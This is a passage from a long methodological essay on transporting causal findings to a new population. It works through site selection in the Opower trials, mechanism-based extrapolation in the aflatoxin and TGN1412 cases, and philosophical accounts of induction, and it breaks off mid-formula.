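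In the replication data, these intervals had high coverage. They were also shorter than worst-case bounds, even though Jin and colleagues gave the worst-case method an unrealistic advantage by using all the data to set its allowance for shift. A second version of their intervals draws on other experiments at the same two sites. The analyst calculates the ratio of conditional to covariate shift for hypotheses with outcome data from both sites, finds the range that contains most of these ratios, and applies it to the new hypothesis. The resulting intervals were much shorter still, with coverage close to the intended 95 per cent. This version treats the new hypothesis as one more draw from a pool of hypotheses, so it also assumes exchangeability.

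### Why observed shifts might predict unobserved ones

*Beyond Reweighting* offers a model in which observed differences tend to bound unobserved ones, although logic does not require them to. In the model, a population consists of a huge number of tiny, equally probable groups, defined by both measured and unmeasured characteristics. Multiplying the size of each group by a random factor, drawn independently from the same distribution, produces a second population.

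These factors do not favour any type of person. Age, income and an unmeasured trait such as patience therefore all shift by similar amounts, if we measure each in its own standard deviations. The shift in the measured traits shows how strong the disturbance is, and the same strength applies to the unmeasured ones. In the model, the expected square of a standardized shift is

1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²r

Here n_S and n_T are the sample sizes in source and target, δ is the strength of the disturbance, and *r* is the share of a quantity's variance that comes from people's characteristics, measured or not. This share is 1 for a covariate and lower for the result of a randomized experiment, because some of the result's variation comes from random treatment assignment, which works the same way in both populations. The conditional shift therefore tends to be smaller than the covariate shift.

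The model by itself does not give 95 per cent coverage. If *r* were 1 for the outcome as well, and the analyst had many unrelated covariates, her interval would contain the target's value only about 68 per cent of the time. Coverage is high only if *r* is well below 1 or the sampling conditions happen to help. She also needs several covariates. With age alone, if D had the same age mix as A, *t* would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, however unhealthy D's older people were.

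Here everything changes a little, whereas in a selection diagram a few mechanisms may change without limit while the rest stay fixed. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2026) continues this line of work, using "dense" to mean that the changes are spread over the whole distribution.

Jin and colleagues apply the model only when the target's inputs occur in the source, nobody has manipulated the shift, and the shift does not favour a direction. Deliberately recruiting older participants at a second site violates the last condition. The covariates may then change a lot while the conditional part changes only slightly. In that case, the observed shift overestimates the unobserved one, and the intervals are wider than necessary.

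Recruitment can also cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous. If researchers fill quotas until their second sample matches the first on age and sex, they make *t* small by design, but the samples may still differ in health, education or motivation. A short interval would then reflect the quotas and be only weak evidence that the populations are similar.

### Ten early sites and 101 later ones

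The groups in the replication projects presumably did not join because they expected unusually large effects, but organisations that adopt a new programme early often do so for that reason. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured the effect of such selection using 111 randomized trials of a single energy-conservation programme in the United States. The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips on saving. The trials involved 8.6 million households and 58 electric utilities. The reports were much the same everywhere, so differences in the treatment were unlikely to explain much of the variation in its effect.

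Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the average effect in the next 101. Conditions for prediction were good, with 508,000 households, sites in many parts of the country, and covariates such as house size, heating and past electricity use. He assumed conditional exchangeability between sample and target for the size of the effect, which he calls external unconfoundedness. The table shows the results, adjusted for how often households received reports.

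| | Average reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the later sites, by regression | 1.92% |
| Prediction for the later sites, by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Actual average in the later sites | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

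Adjusting by regression increased the error. More homes in the later sites had electric heating, and in the early sites such homes had saved more, so the adjustment raised the prediction by about 0.24 points. When Allcott predicted the effect at each later site separately, the predictions did not correlate with the actual effects.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap of 0.41 points. Effects varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so if the first ten sites had been chosen by lottery, their average would usually have been within about 0.3 points of the average for the rest. By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.41 points or more would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such lotteries. The relevant number of draws is the ten sites, not the half a million households.

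Allcott traces the gap to several kinds of selection. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more willing to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until other utilities had shown that it worked or until conservation rules became stricter, and its effects on their customers were smaller. Many utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity, which could save the most, before extending the programme to others. A site's place in the sequence therefore helped predict the size of its effect, so the sites were not exchangeable.

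Nobody had to act badly for this to happen, since it makes sense to start where a programme is likely to do most good. It would also have been hard to correct for in advance. The company's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities, starting with people they knew, to sign up the first ten. An analyst who had asked about this would have had reason to doubt that the ten were typical, but she might not have known whether their results were too high or too low. Large utilities, for example, had more reason to adopt the programme because they could spread its fixed costs over more customers. Their customers tend to live in cities, where people know their neighbours less well and may care less about being compared with them, so selection by size would have made the early results too low.

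Even the full set of 111 trials may not support an unbiased prediction for the whole country. Opower's partners still differed from other large utilities in income, environmentalism and ownership, and Allcott found signs of selection on unmeasured characteristics. A World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study points out that measuring every relevant characteristic of a site is hard.

This is one programme, and its evidence concerns the size of an effect more than its existence. Estimated savings ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent across the 111 sites, so anyone who concluded from the first ten merely that the reports reduce electricity use would have been right at every site. The stakes can be higher in medicine. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low mortality,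 and they found the operation effective. Its use then nearly doubled, but mortality turned out to be significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

### Choosing sites at random

A lottery prevents this kind of selection. Allcott shows why it helps by distinguishing two assumptions. Applying a result from one site to a single other site requires assuming that similar people respond equally at both, which is rarely plausible. With many trial sites and many target sites, the effects can differ from site to site, provided the differences average out. They will average out if a lottery decides which of a large number of sites hold trials.

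Suppose a ministry lists twenty regions and picks nineteen at random to trial a programme. Because it ran the draw, the ministry knows that the remaining region has exactly a 5 per cent chance of being the one where the programme does worst, barring ties. This holds whatever the regions are like and however the programme works.

Few evaluations choose sites in this way. The evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, a 1982 American law, was meant to select sites at random within 20 groups defined by size, region and a measure of quality. Its planners approached 200 training sites, and 16 agreed. Random selection among willing sites can support conclusions only about willing sites. Some studies instead choose places for their variety. The RAND Health Insurance experiment, for example, ran in several cities that differed in size and region. This is a reasonable substitute, but it does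 not give each place a known probability of being selected.

A lottery also gives less support for a conclusion about a region named in advance. Suppose the ministry draws only three of the twenty regions, and D is not among them. The results support an estimate of the average among the other seventeen. They also support the claim that a region picked at random from the seventeen has at most a one in four chance of doing worse than all three sources. But the authorities of D did not pick their region at random. If D is the region where the programme works worst, it will do worse than the sources in every draw that leaves it out.

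To apply the one-in-four figure to D, its authorities must also be able to say that they know of nothing relevant that sets it apart from the other regions. They already know that 80 per cent of its people are older, but they can adjust for age and treat only the gains within each age group as exchangeable. Allcott tested this kind of conditional premise. If they also know that D has fewer clinics than the other regions, and suspect that health affects the gain, they can no longer treat those gains as exchangeable unless they adjust for health too.

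### Exchangeability as a premise about the target

The two-worlds argument implies that the trials in A, B and C cannot confirm that D came from the same pool, though they can refute exchangeability. If effects shrink from earlier sites to later ones, for example, the order of the sites matters, and a still later target is probably not typical of the whole series.

An analyst might instead argue from experience that new regions have usually fallen within the range of earlier ones, so D probably will too. This argument treats the present case as exchangeable with the past ones. The intervals in *Beyond Reweighting* depend on a similar step, because they apply a relation found in pairs of observed sites to a pair whose second site is unobserved. Both arguments replace a premise about D with a premise about a wider pool, and one can also ask what justifies the new premise.

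Replacing the old premise can still be worthwhile, because the new one may have evidence that the old one lacked. Records may well exist of how A, B and C came to hold trials and D did not, such as the list of candidates, the invitations, the refusals and the result of a draw. Before any of the later Opower trials began, an outsider could have examined how the company found its first ten clients. If a lottery chose the sites, the justification ends with a procedure that people can inspect, at least for claims about the pool the lottery drew from.

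Treating D as one more draw from the same pool gives the analyst a weaker conclusion. She can no longer report 8.4 points as the gain in D. She can only estimate the gain for regions of its kind and put a limit on how often a new region will do worse than all those already tried. With three sources that limit is one in four, which may be too high for a ministry with a large budget at stake. If she suspects that D is more likely than the others to be the exception, she can treat how many times more likely as a sensitivity parameter and find the value at which the decision would change.

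Without a lottery, records of how the sites came to take part are not enough. Allcott could explain the Opower results because he had some idea of why households save electricity, and so of which reasons for joining early would also affect the savings. In D, the analyst would need to know whether anything that kept the region out of the trials, such as a shortage of clinics, also changes the programme's effect on older people.

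## Justifying the assumption from knowledge of mechanisms

To find out whether a shortage of clinics would weaken the programme in region D, the analyst needs some idea of how the programme raises scores. A mechanism is the process by which a cause produces its effect, such as the steps by which a drug lowers the risk of stroke. If she knows the mechanism and has grounds to think it would operate in D as it does in A, B and C, she has a reason to expect the same gain.

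Doctors often argue this way. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives the example of a trial that excludes everyone over 60. The treatment will probably work for a patient of 61, because the relevant bodily processes change slowly with age, but it may not work for a patient of 90. The argument depends on knowing something about the bodies of people outside the trial. It is less clear how the analyst could know the corresponding facts about D, where nobody has taken part in the programme.

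### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this difficulty in the 1990s as an objection to animal experiments. They accepted that animals are a good source of hypotheses about humans but doubted that animal experiments could test them, because two species can perform the same function by different means. Humans, rats and pigs all excrete phenol by first attaching another chemical to it, but humans use sulphate for about 80 per cent of the phenol, rats for 45 per cent, and pigs for hardly any. To rule out such differences, a researcher has to study the mechanism in humans, and once she understands it well enough there, she no longer needs the animal.

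Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott explains that Steel starts from the premise that extrapolation is worth attempting only when researchers can learn little by studying the target directly. They must therefore show that a model is suitable while knowing only part of what happens in the target.

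The circle is easiest to see in a short causal chain. Suppose that in the source X causes Z and Z causes Y. To check that the target has the same mechanism, a researcher might establish that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But Khosrowi points out that she would then know that X causes Y in the target without having used the source. The same problem arises with the parameter *g*, which measures how strongly the programme's effect depends on age. She could estimate *g* in D by giving the programme to some younger and some older people there and comparing their gains, but this would also measure the effect she wanted to predict.

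### Comparative process tracing

Steel's answer is a method called comparative process tracing. Process tracing means reconstructing a mechanism step by step, by looking for the traces that each step would leave if it occurred. The method has two stages:

1. Trace the mechanism in the model, where experiments are possible.
2. Compare the model with the target only at the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter.

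Researchers can use knowledge of related cases to decide where to look. For example, toxicologists know that species often differ in how they metabolize a poison, and that this often determines whether it causes cancer. *Models and mechanisms* also proposes comparative process tracing and presents it as a response to two challenges. A method of extrapolation has to work even when the model and target differ in relevant ways, and it has to use limited information about the target to establish that the model is suitable.

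Steel reduces the number of comparisons further by looking downstream, at steps close to the outcome. Take a chain of seven variables:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose that C is the exposure, Y is the disease, and E is a bottleneck, a step that any influence of C on Y must pass through. Suppose also that species are likely to differ at Z and E. If a change in C produces a change in E in the target, then any species differences at the steps between C and E have not blocked the influence, so the researcher does not need to examine those steps (X, A, Z and B).

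This saves much work but still depends on two premises. E must be a bottleneck in the target, with no second route from C to Y that raises or lowers the risk, and the last step, from E to Y, must work in the target as it does in the model. Even then, the argument shows only that C contributes to Y in the target, not by how much, and the authorities of D need to know whether the average gain exceeds 5 points.

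### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce in spoiled food. Researchers had shown experimentally that it causes liver cancer in rats, but had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of the disease. Feeding the poison to volunteers would have been unethical. The question was whether humans resemble rats or mice in this respect.

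AOP-Wiki, a database in which toxicologists record the steps from exposure to harm, describes how the mechanism begins. The liver first converts the poison into a reactive form, which binds to DNA and forms an adduct. If the cell doesn't repair the damage properly, this can lead to mutations and eventually cancer. However, a second phase of metabolism can make the reactive form harmless before it reaches the DNA.

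| Step | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body converts the poison into its reactive form | Yes, at a higher rate | Yes | Yes |
| A second phase of metabolism makes it harmless | Very effectively | Much less effectively | Much less effectively |
| Characteristic mutations follow exposure | — | In living animals | In cultured cells |
| Liver cancer follows exposure | Not found | Yes | To be inferred |

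All three species convert the poison in much the same way at the first step, so a researcher who compared only that step would have learned little. Mice and rats differ at the second step, where humans resemble rats. Later in the process, the poison bound to DNA in rats' liver cells at the sites of guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. Those cells then had unusually many mutations in which a guanine-cytosine pair became an adenine-thymine pair. Human cells in the laboratory showed the same mutation. It also appeared in the activated oncogenes (genes that promote cancer) of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model.

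Researchers also counted adducts and found considerably more in human cells than in rats. Trott suggests that the effect in rats might therefore be a lower bound on the effect in humans, but cautions that the difference may arise because the human cells were in a dish and the rats' cells were in living animals. To rule this out, one would have to compare human and rat cells in the same conditions. Even then, more adducts would imply a larger risk only if each adduct were about as dangerous in a human as in a rat.

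### Whether the human evidence makes the rats redundant

Howick and colleagues deny that the aflatoxin case escapes the circle. Steel relies on human data to show that each of the two phases of metabolism is similar in rats and humans. They argue that researchers who have those human data no longer need the rats. They also object that the human study of the second phase used blood samples and did not measure any clinical outcome.

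Each of these two complaints weakens the other. A study of metabolism in blood samples does not show that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, so it cannot make the rat studies redundant. The rat studies link exposure and mutation to tumours, and the human samples give a reason to think that exposure leads to similar mutations in people. Both are needed to justify the conclusion that aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

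The objection is harder to answer at the last step. Howick and colleagues argue that knowledge of what happens after the bottleneck must come from studies of the target. Steel replies, in effect, that it can come from experience with other compounds and related species, in which such steps have turned out to be alike. This avoids the circularity, but it assumes that this compound and these species follow the usual pattern. That assumption is also about an unobserved case, but it has more evidence behind it than a bare assertion that humans are like rats.

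In his later paper, Khosrowi argues that redundancy is a matter of degree, and renames the problem the extrapolator's bind. The problem arises even when an analyst does not already know the answer, if her evidence about the target and her background knowledge make the source results nearly irrelevant. He suggests two tests of relevance: how much the conclusion would change if the source results had been different, and how much confidence those results add to a conclusion that stays the same.

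Region D illustrates both tests. Suppose again that older people gain 12 points if they are in good health and 2 if they are not, and that a survey finds only one in five of them healthy in D. The predicted average gain for the whole region is then 3.6 points. If the trials had found a gain of 20 points for healthy older people, the prediction would have been about 4.9, so the trials still matter. Now suppose the authorities run a large pilot in D with people of all ages and measure an average gain of 3.6 directly. Changing the results from A, B and C would then have little effect on the conclusion. A small pilot would fall between these cases, because its estimate would be uncertain and the trials could still add confidence.

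The more detail an analyst collects about the target to support a precise prediction, the less she depends on the source. Khosrowi thinks this threatens a central hope of evidence-based policy, that governments can build libraries of trial results and apply them anywhere. He makes the same criticism of selection diagrams. In his view, researchers rarely know enough to say that two populations share a causal graph, and if they did, they could often work out the effect in the target without the source.

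Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, rejects the demand to break the circle, at least for inferences that predict an effect. He argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when such inferences are good, and that some of them are deductive. He is partly right, because an argument does not become invalid when an analyst could have reached its conclusion by a shorter route. If the authorities of D learn so much about their region that they can ignore the trials, they have wasted the money spent on the trials, but their prediction is no worse. The circularity objection is more about usefulness than logic. It matters here because the outcomes in D are missing, and a method that requires them cannot help the people who need it.

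### Programmes that nobody has tried in the target

People had been eating aflatoxin long before anyone studied it, and some of them had liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was a cause of cancers that had already occurred, a problem Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation. They could check whether the association between aflatoxin and liver cancer remained after they controlled for hepatitis B, and it did. A government considering a new programme faces what he calls predictive extrapolation, in which neither the programme nor its effects have yet occurred in the target.

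Khosrowi's example is the distribution of free bed nets treated with insecticide. In one population, the nets reduce malaria because people hang them over their beds. In another, people might use them for fishing. Suppose an analyst wants to check the mechanism in a place without nets:

free nets → nets properly installed → less malaria

Statistics collected there cannot help, because nobody there has a free net or a properly installed net. Since neither number varies, she cannot see whether one depends on the other or whether malaria depends on either. She could learn this by handing out nets, but that would be the trial she hoped to avoid. Steel himself recognized that researchers can examine how a programme operates only where it is running. Data on an earlier programme might help, but only if she can assume that people would respond to the nets in a similar way.

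She can still study parts of the mechanism. She could collect mosquitoes from the area and test whether the insecticide kills them. She could also ask residents what they would do with a free net, or ask people who know the area well. Residents may not know how they would behave, and they may give the answer most likely to get them a net. Khosrowi therefore recommends combining several sources and asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves. Such evidence can support the premise that the nets would work in the same way as elsewhere, but it can't show how much malaria would fall. She can then estimate that with a quantitative method such as reweighting.

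This seems to me the most useful part of his argument, because it separates checking a mechanism from estimating an effect. Interviews are poor evidence about an average gain of 8.4 points but may be good evidence about whether people would use a net for fishing.

Some interventions also change the mechanism they rely on. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone benefited, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But growing two crops required a fast harvest, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters and hired fewer people. The owners then had less reason to hold feasts and pay bonuses, which had helped them secure labour. An account of the village economy that was correct before the project would therefore have been wrong afterwards.

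### Incomplete and unstable mechanisms

Knowledge of a mechanism may be wrong, and Howick and colleagues consider this a common problem in medicine. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack appeared to raise the risk of sudden death, so doctors once believed that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. But in a randomized trial, 4.5 per cent of patients who took encainide or flecainide died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those who took a placebo.

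The extra beats looked like a bottleneck, so a researcher using Steel's method might have confirmed that the drugs suppressed them in the target population and inferred that the drugs would reduce deaths. But the drugs also affected the heart in another way that nobody had suspected, and a comparison at one step cannot detect an effect that bypasses that step.

A mechanism may also behave differently outside the laboratory. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and hormones. But in a clinical study, it did not lower levels of the hormones researchers measured, presumably because the body compensated. Scientists usually discover mechanisms by excluding everything that might interfere with them, so applying their findings to ordinary patients is a further transfer that needs its own support.

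Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms can act paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. A defender might reply that each paradox has a hidden cause and would disappear under a complete account of the mechanism. Howick and colleagues answer that this reply assumes determinism, which requires a separate argument. The dispute makes little difference to the analyst, because she cannot base a prediction on a cause she does not know about.

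They still accept some reasoning from mechanisms. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. The liver breaks down the drug, and frail elderly people often have reduced liver function, which should have made doctors suspicious before anyone died.

The example suggests that it is easier to undermine a premise with knowledge of mechanisms than to establish it. One known difference at an important step is enough to cast doubt on a transfer, but to support the transfer, a researcher needs to know that no important difference exists at any step, including steps she has not discovered.

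### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was a laboratory-made antibody, a protein that bound to CD28, a receptor on the immune cells called T cells. Its developers hoped it would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis. They tested it on cynomolgus macaques, which seemed a sound choice because, as far as they knew, the part of CD28 that the antibody binds to was the same in macaques and humans.

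The macaques tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For the first trial in humans, at Northwick Park Hospital in London in March 2006, the researchers chose a starting dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the macaques' dose. The six healthy men who received it began to fall ill within about 90 minutes. Within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs, though they survived. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to trigger inflammation.

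The failure of the animal studies remained unexplained for several years. Pallardy and Hünig (2010), in *Primate testing of TGN1412*, discuss an explanation from the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control in Britain. The most likely source of the cytokines was effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has had before. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in cynomolgus macaques.

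The developers had found a real similarity, but only at the first step of the mechanism. The antibody could bind to CD28 in both species, but only humans had CD28 on the cells that did the damage. A safety margin of 500 protects volunteers if humans are more sensitive than macaques by a factor of less than 500, but not if macaques lack the dangerous response altogether. If the explanation is right, raising the dose in macaques would not have revealed the danger, because their effector memory cells had no CD28 for the antibody to bind to.

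Researchers had looked further downstream, at the release of cytokines by human blood cells, but their tests gave no warning. Understanding Animal Research's *The clinical trial tragedy (testing the medicine TGN1412) at Northwick Park* reports that the expert inquiry called these tests a "striking failure". The organisation defends the use of animals in research and has an interest in pointing this out, but the failure matters for Steel's method because evidence from isolated human cells, which helped in the aflatoxin case, misled researchers here.

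Human cells exposed to aflatoxin developed mutations, which showed that this step can occur in human tissue. But blood cells that don't react to an antibody in a dish could still react in a living body, if the body supplies something the dish lacks. A negative result from an isolated part is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless researchers have shown that the test detects the same reaction when other drugs cause it. Even a positive result may not carry over to the whole body, as St John's wort shows.

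*Animal extrapolation in preclinical studies* uses the TGN1412 case to criticize what it calls the transportation view, on which researchers carry a prediction from a mechanism in one model to the corresponding mechanism in humans. It proposes a "chimera view" instead, on which researchers form a hypothesis about how the human organism works, support it with combined results from several organisms, and use it to predict only a general framework of effects. This view makes it easier to ask which human cells carry the receptor that TGN1412 targets, a question that someone comparing macaques and humans as whole organisms might overlook. The chimera view might not have saved the volunteers, since the hypothesis would still have needed the right information about effector memory cells.

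### Starting from the target

Reiss (2018) takes a similar idea further in *Against external validity*. He thinks researchers should begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would support it, rather than first establish a result in a model and then ask whether it extends to the target.

Part of his case is a calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a result is right about the model, *r* the probability that it then carries over, and *p* the probability that a direct study of the target would give to the same hypothesis. Extrapolation is worthwhile only if

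rq > p

Suppose the best direct study gives a conclusion a probability of 0.7, and results from the model carry over to the target 85 per cent of the time. The result in the model must then be more than 82 per cent certain to give the conclusion a higher probability, because that certainty is multiplied by the chance that the result carries over. An excellent experiment on the wrong population may therefore be less informative than a mediocre study of the right one. This calculation treats the two routes as alternatives, but researchers can often combine them. In D, however, there is no direct study of the programme's effect.

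Reiss distinguishes support for a hypothesis from warrant. Evidence supports a hypothesis if we should expect to see that evidence when the hypothesis is true. Warrant depends on how many of the relevant alternative explanations researchers have ruled out. Animal experiments can support a hypothesis about humans without any claim that the animal is a good model of humans. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has found that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals causes cancer in at least one species. So if a new substance causes cancer in humans, we should expect it to cause cancer in some animal species too.

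That support may be slight. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in ten suspected substances causes cancer in humans, and that all of the carcinogens test positive in some species, but so do half of the harmless substances. A positive test then raises the probability that a substance is carcinogenic from 10 to only about 18 per cent. Reiss agrees that support of this kind provides no warrant by itself. His claim that external validity plays no role in it is harder to accept, because the IARC's finding concerns substances already known to be carcinogens, and applying it to a new substance assumes that the new one resembles them.

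His best example is vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. Rats and mice exposed to it developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare cancer, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. Liver cancer has many causes, so an excess of more common liver cancers would have been hard to interpret, but there were few other possible explanations for such a rare form. The human cases provided the evidence, and researchers knew to look for them because of the animal studies.

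That method needs outcomes from the target, which the authorities of D do not have, but they can still start the same way. The programme becomes worthwhile if D's older people gain more than 5.75 points. The authorities can ask what else would have to be true of D for that to happen, rather than whether the result from A, B and C is externally valid, and then work out which of those things they can check now.

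Nancy Cartwright's account of evidence leads to the same practice. According to Khosrowi, she holds that anyone who claims a policy will work in a new place should be able to state a sound argument for it, with the trial result as one premise and the necessary similarities as others. The conclusions in her examples are usually modest, for instance that a policy will help at least some people in the target.

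One of her cases shows what this can achieve. As Howick and colleagues recount it, a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave young children extra food at its own sites and provided nutrition education, along with health care and extra food for women. Severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The argument for the project might have run as follows:

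1. In Tamil Nadu, extra food and nutrition education reduced malnutrition among young children.
2. They did so because the children received the food in addition to their usual meals, and because their mothers controlled what they ate at home.
3. In Bangladesh, mothers also control what their children eat.
4. In Bangladesh, the food would also be an addition.
5. Therefore the project would reduce malnutrition in Bangladesh.

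The third premise was often false because men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many joint households the mother-in-law was in charge of domestic matters. The fourth was also often false because families gave the food to other members or used it in place of what the child would have eaten anyway. Anyone familiar with rural households could have questioned the third premise before the project began. Such information about the target bears on the prediction without already including the project's outcome.

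Howick and colleagues are less impressed, because the explanation came after the failure. They also imagine planners who correct the problem by giving food directly to mothers, which provokes resentment and abuse from husbands and mothers-in-law. Writing down the premises makes it possible to check them, but does not ensure that the list is complete. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have proved that a policy will work, but a weaker criticism of using the argument to discover that a policy will fail.

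### Indirect evidence from region D

The authorities of D can now look for evidence about the steps of the programme's mechanism. Suppose the trial records show that people in poor health missed most of the classes. They also show that older people who attended regularly gained 12 points, while those who attended irregularly gained 2. A few participants in poor health whom the organisers drove to class gained 12 points as well, which suggests that attendance causes the larger gain and that health matters because it affects attendance.

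The analyst cannot observe attendance at a programme that D does not have, but D may have other evening classes for older people, with registers. If a share *s* of older people would attend regularly, their average gain is

12s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 10s

This exceeds 5.75 points when *s* is above 0.375. She therefore needs to know only whether more than three in eight older people would attend, and a rough estimate may be enough. If the registers and some interviews suggest that only one in five would, the prediction for older people is 4 points, and the authorities have a good reason to reject the programme or to pay for transport. If they suggest that four in five would, the prediction matches the original figure of 10, which this check could have contradicted.

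The registers don't show how much anyone would gain from the programme. The 12 and the 2 still come from A, B and C, so the trials remain relevant and the analyst avoids the extrapolator's bind. The IARC follows a similar rule. When direct evidence from humans is inadequate, it may still classify a substance as probably carcinogenic to humans if there is sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. According to Reiss, the IARC has rarely raised a substance to that category because of animal evidence.

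Indirect evidence of this sort works when three conditions are met: experiments in the sources have shown which step matters, researchers can observe that step in the target without introducing the programme, and they have some reason to think the remaining steps are stable. The bed net case meets the second condition in part, since researchers can test mosquitoes but household behaviour is harder to observe. The TGN1412 case failed the first condition because nobody knew that effector memory cells were the ones to examine.

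The third condition is the hardest to meet in D. Older people there might attend every class and still gain only 4 points, perhaps because few of them speak the language of instruction well. The analyst can and should check that too, but the two-worlds argument applies again to whatever she has not checked. Each successful check removes one way the premise could be false. When she stops, some premise about the remaining steps will still lack evidence from D, and she will have to decide whether she is justified in believing it.

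## Whether an untested assumption may be believed or only adopted

The analyst of region D is left with a premise, which might be the original claim that older people there would gain 10 points or a narrower claim about one step of the mechanism. She could believe the original claim, for example, which means taking it to be true. Or she could only adopt it, which means reasoning and acting as if it were true, for some purpose, without being convinced. Philosophers have several accounts of when such attitudes are reasonable, and they developed most of them in response to a much older problem.

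### Hume's problem and region D

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies conclusions about things nobody has observed. Deductive logic does not justify them, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun has always risen and will not rise tomorrow. The past success of such reasoning does not justify them either, because expecting that success to continue relies on the same kind of reasoning. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, quotes a modern version of this dilemma that covers every inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises.

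The step to older people in D is such an inference, so Hume's problem applies to it. But the problem applies equally to the next thousand older people who enrol in region A, and few people would object if the analyst expected them to gain about 10 points too. The prediction for D is harder to justify because there is positive reason to expect the effect to change. Opower's later sites saved less electricity than its early ones, and the replication projects found differences between sites that measured covariates could not explain.

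Solving Hume's problem would therefore not show that older people in D gain 10 points. The analyst can make progress without solving it, because her doubts have particular grounds, such as a shortage of clinics, and she can look for evidence about those. The contrast also counts against any account on which she may rely on a premise simply because she has no reason to think it false.

### Background facts as a licence

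Norton thinks philosophers have failed to justify induction because they looked for a universal rule. In his material theory, facts about a particular subject justify each inductive inference. Chemists can conclude from a few samples of bismuth that all bismuth melts at 271 °C, because samples of one element generally have the same physical properties. Some elements come in more than one form, so the conclusion could still be wrong.

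The inference from A, B and C to every region has the same form, but it is not well established that regions generally respond alike to evening classes. The best argument for Norton's theory seems to be that it explains why three samples of an element can justify a general conclusion when nineteen agreeing regions might not, which is hard to explain by counting cases.

On this theory, the analyst may believe the premise if she knows a fact that licenses it, for instance that older people who regularly attend such classes learn roughly as much wherever they live. Evidence about mechanisms can supply such facts. But a supposed fact licenses the premise only if it is true, so she needs grounds for believing it. Those grounds will include another inductive inference, which needs its own licensing fact.

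Several critics, including Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Worrall, doubt that this regress can end satisfactorily. Thomas Kelly asks us to imagine everything a person knew just before she first learned something by induction. She had only her observations and what she could deduce from them, and none of that was general enough to justify a first inductive inference.

Norton replies that the critics picture knowledge as a tower, in which each layer rests only on the layers below, whereas mature science is more like an arch, whose stones hold one another up. For example, astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies elliptical orbits, and Newton could also infer the law from the fact that planets follow very nearly the same ellipse on each orbit. Scientists can build such a structure by proposing a hypothesis provisionally and using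 it to license other inferences, provided they later find support for it.

That may describe physics well, but it helps the analyst less. Her premise about older people is a provisional hypothesis, and the authorities have to decide before she can revisit it. If research on adult education were as tightly connected as chemistry, she might find enough support for the premise elsewhere. She has only three trials and a census, so she still lacks a justification for it.

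*The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, objects that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about proper standards and aims, not on material facts. Two analysts of D could agree on every background fact and still disagree about whether three trials and some interviews are enough.

### Justification relative to a model

Computer scientists have their own version of Hume's problem, the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, and a learner has tried six of the kinds. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possible cases. Whatever she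 predicts, both predictions are right in one case, only one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the remaining case. If the four cases are equally probable, every method of prediction has an average error of one half on these two kinds.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends on treating all possible situations as equally probable, which amounts to assuming that observed cases contain no information about unobserved ones. They accept the weaker result that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

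Most standard methods, they point out, use more than data. They also require a model, which is where the user states her assumptions. One such method, empirical risk minimization, chooses the rule with the fewest errors in the sample from a list of candidates that the user supplies. If the list contains *m* rules and the sample contains *n* independent cases from one distribution, the chosen rule's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

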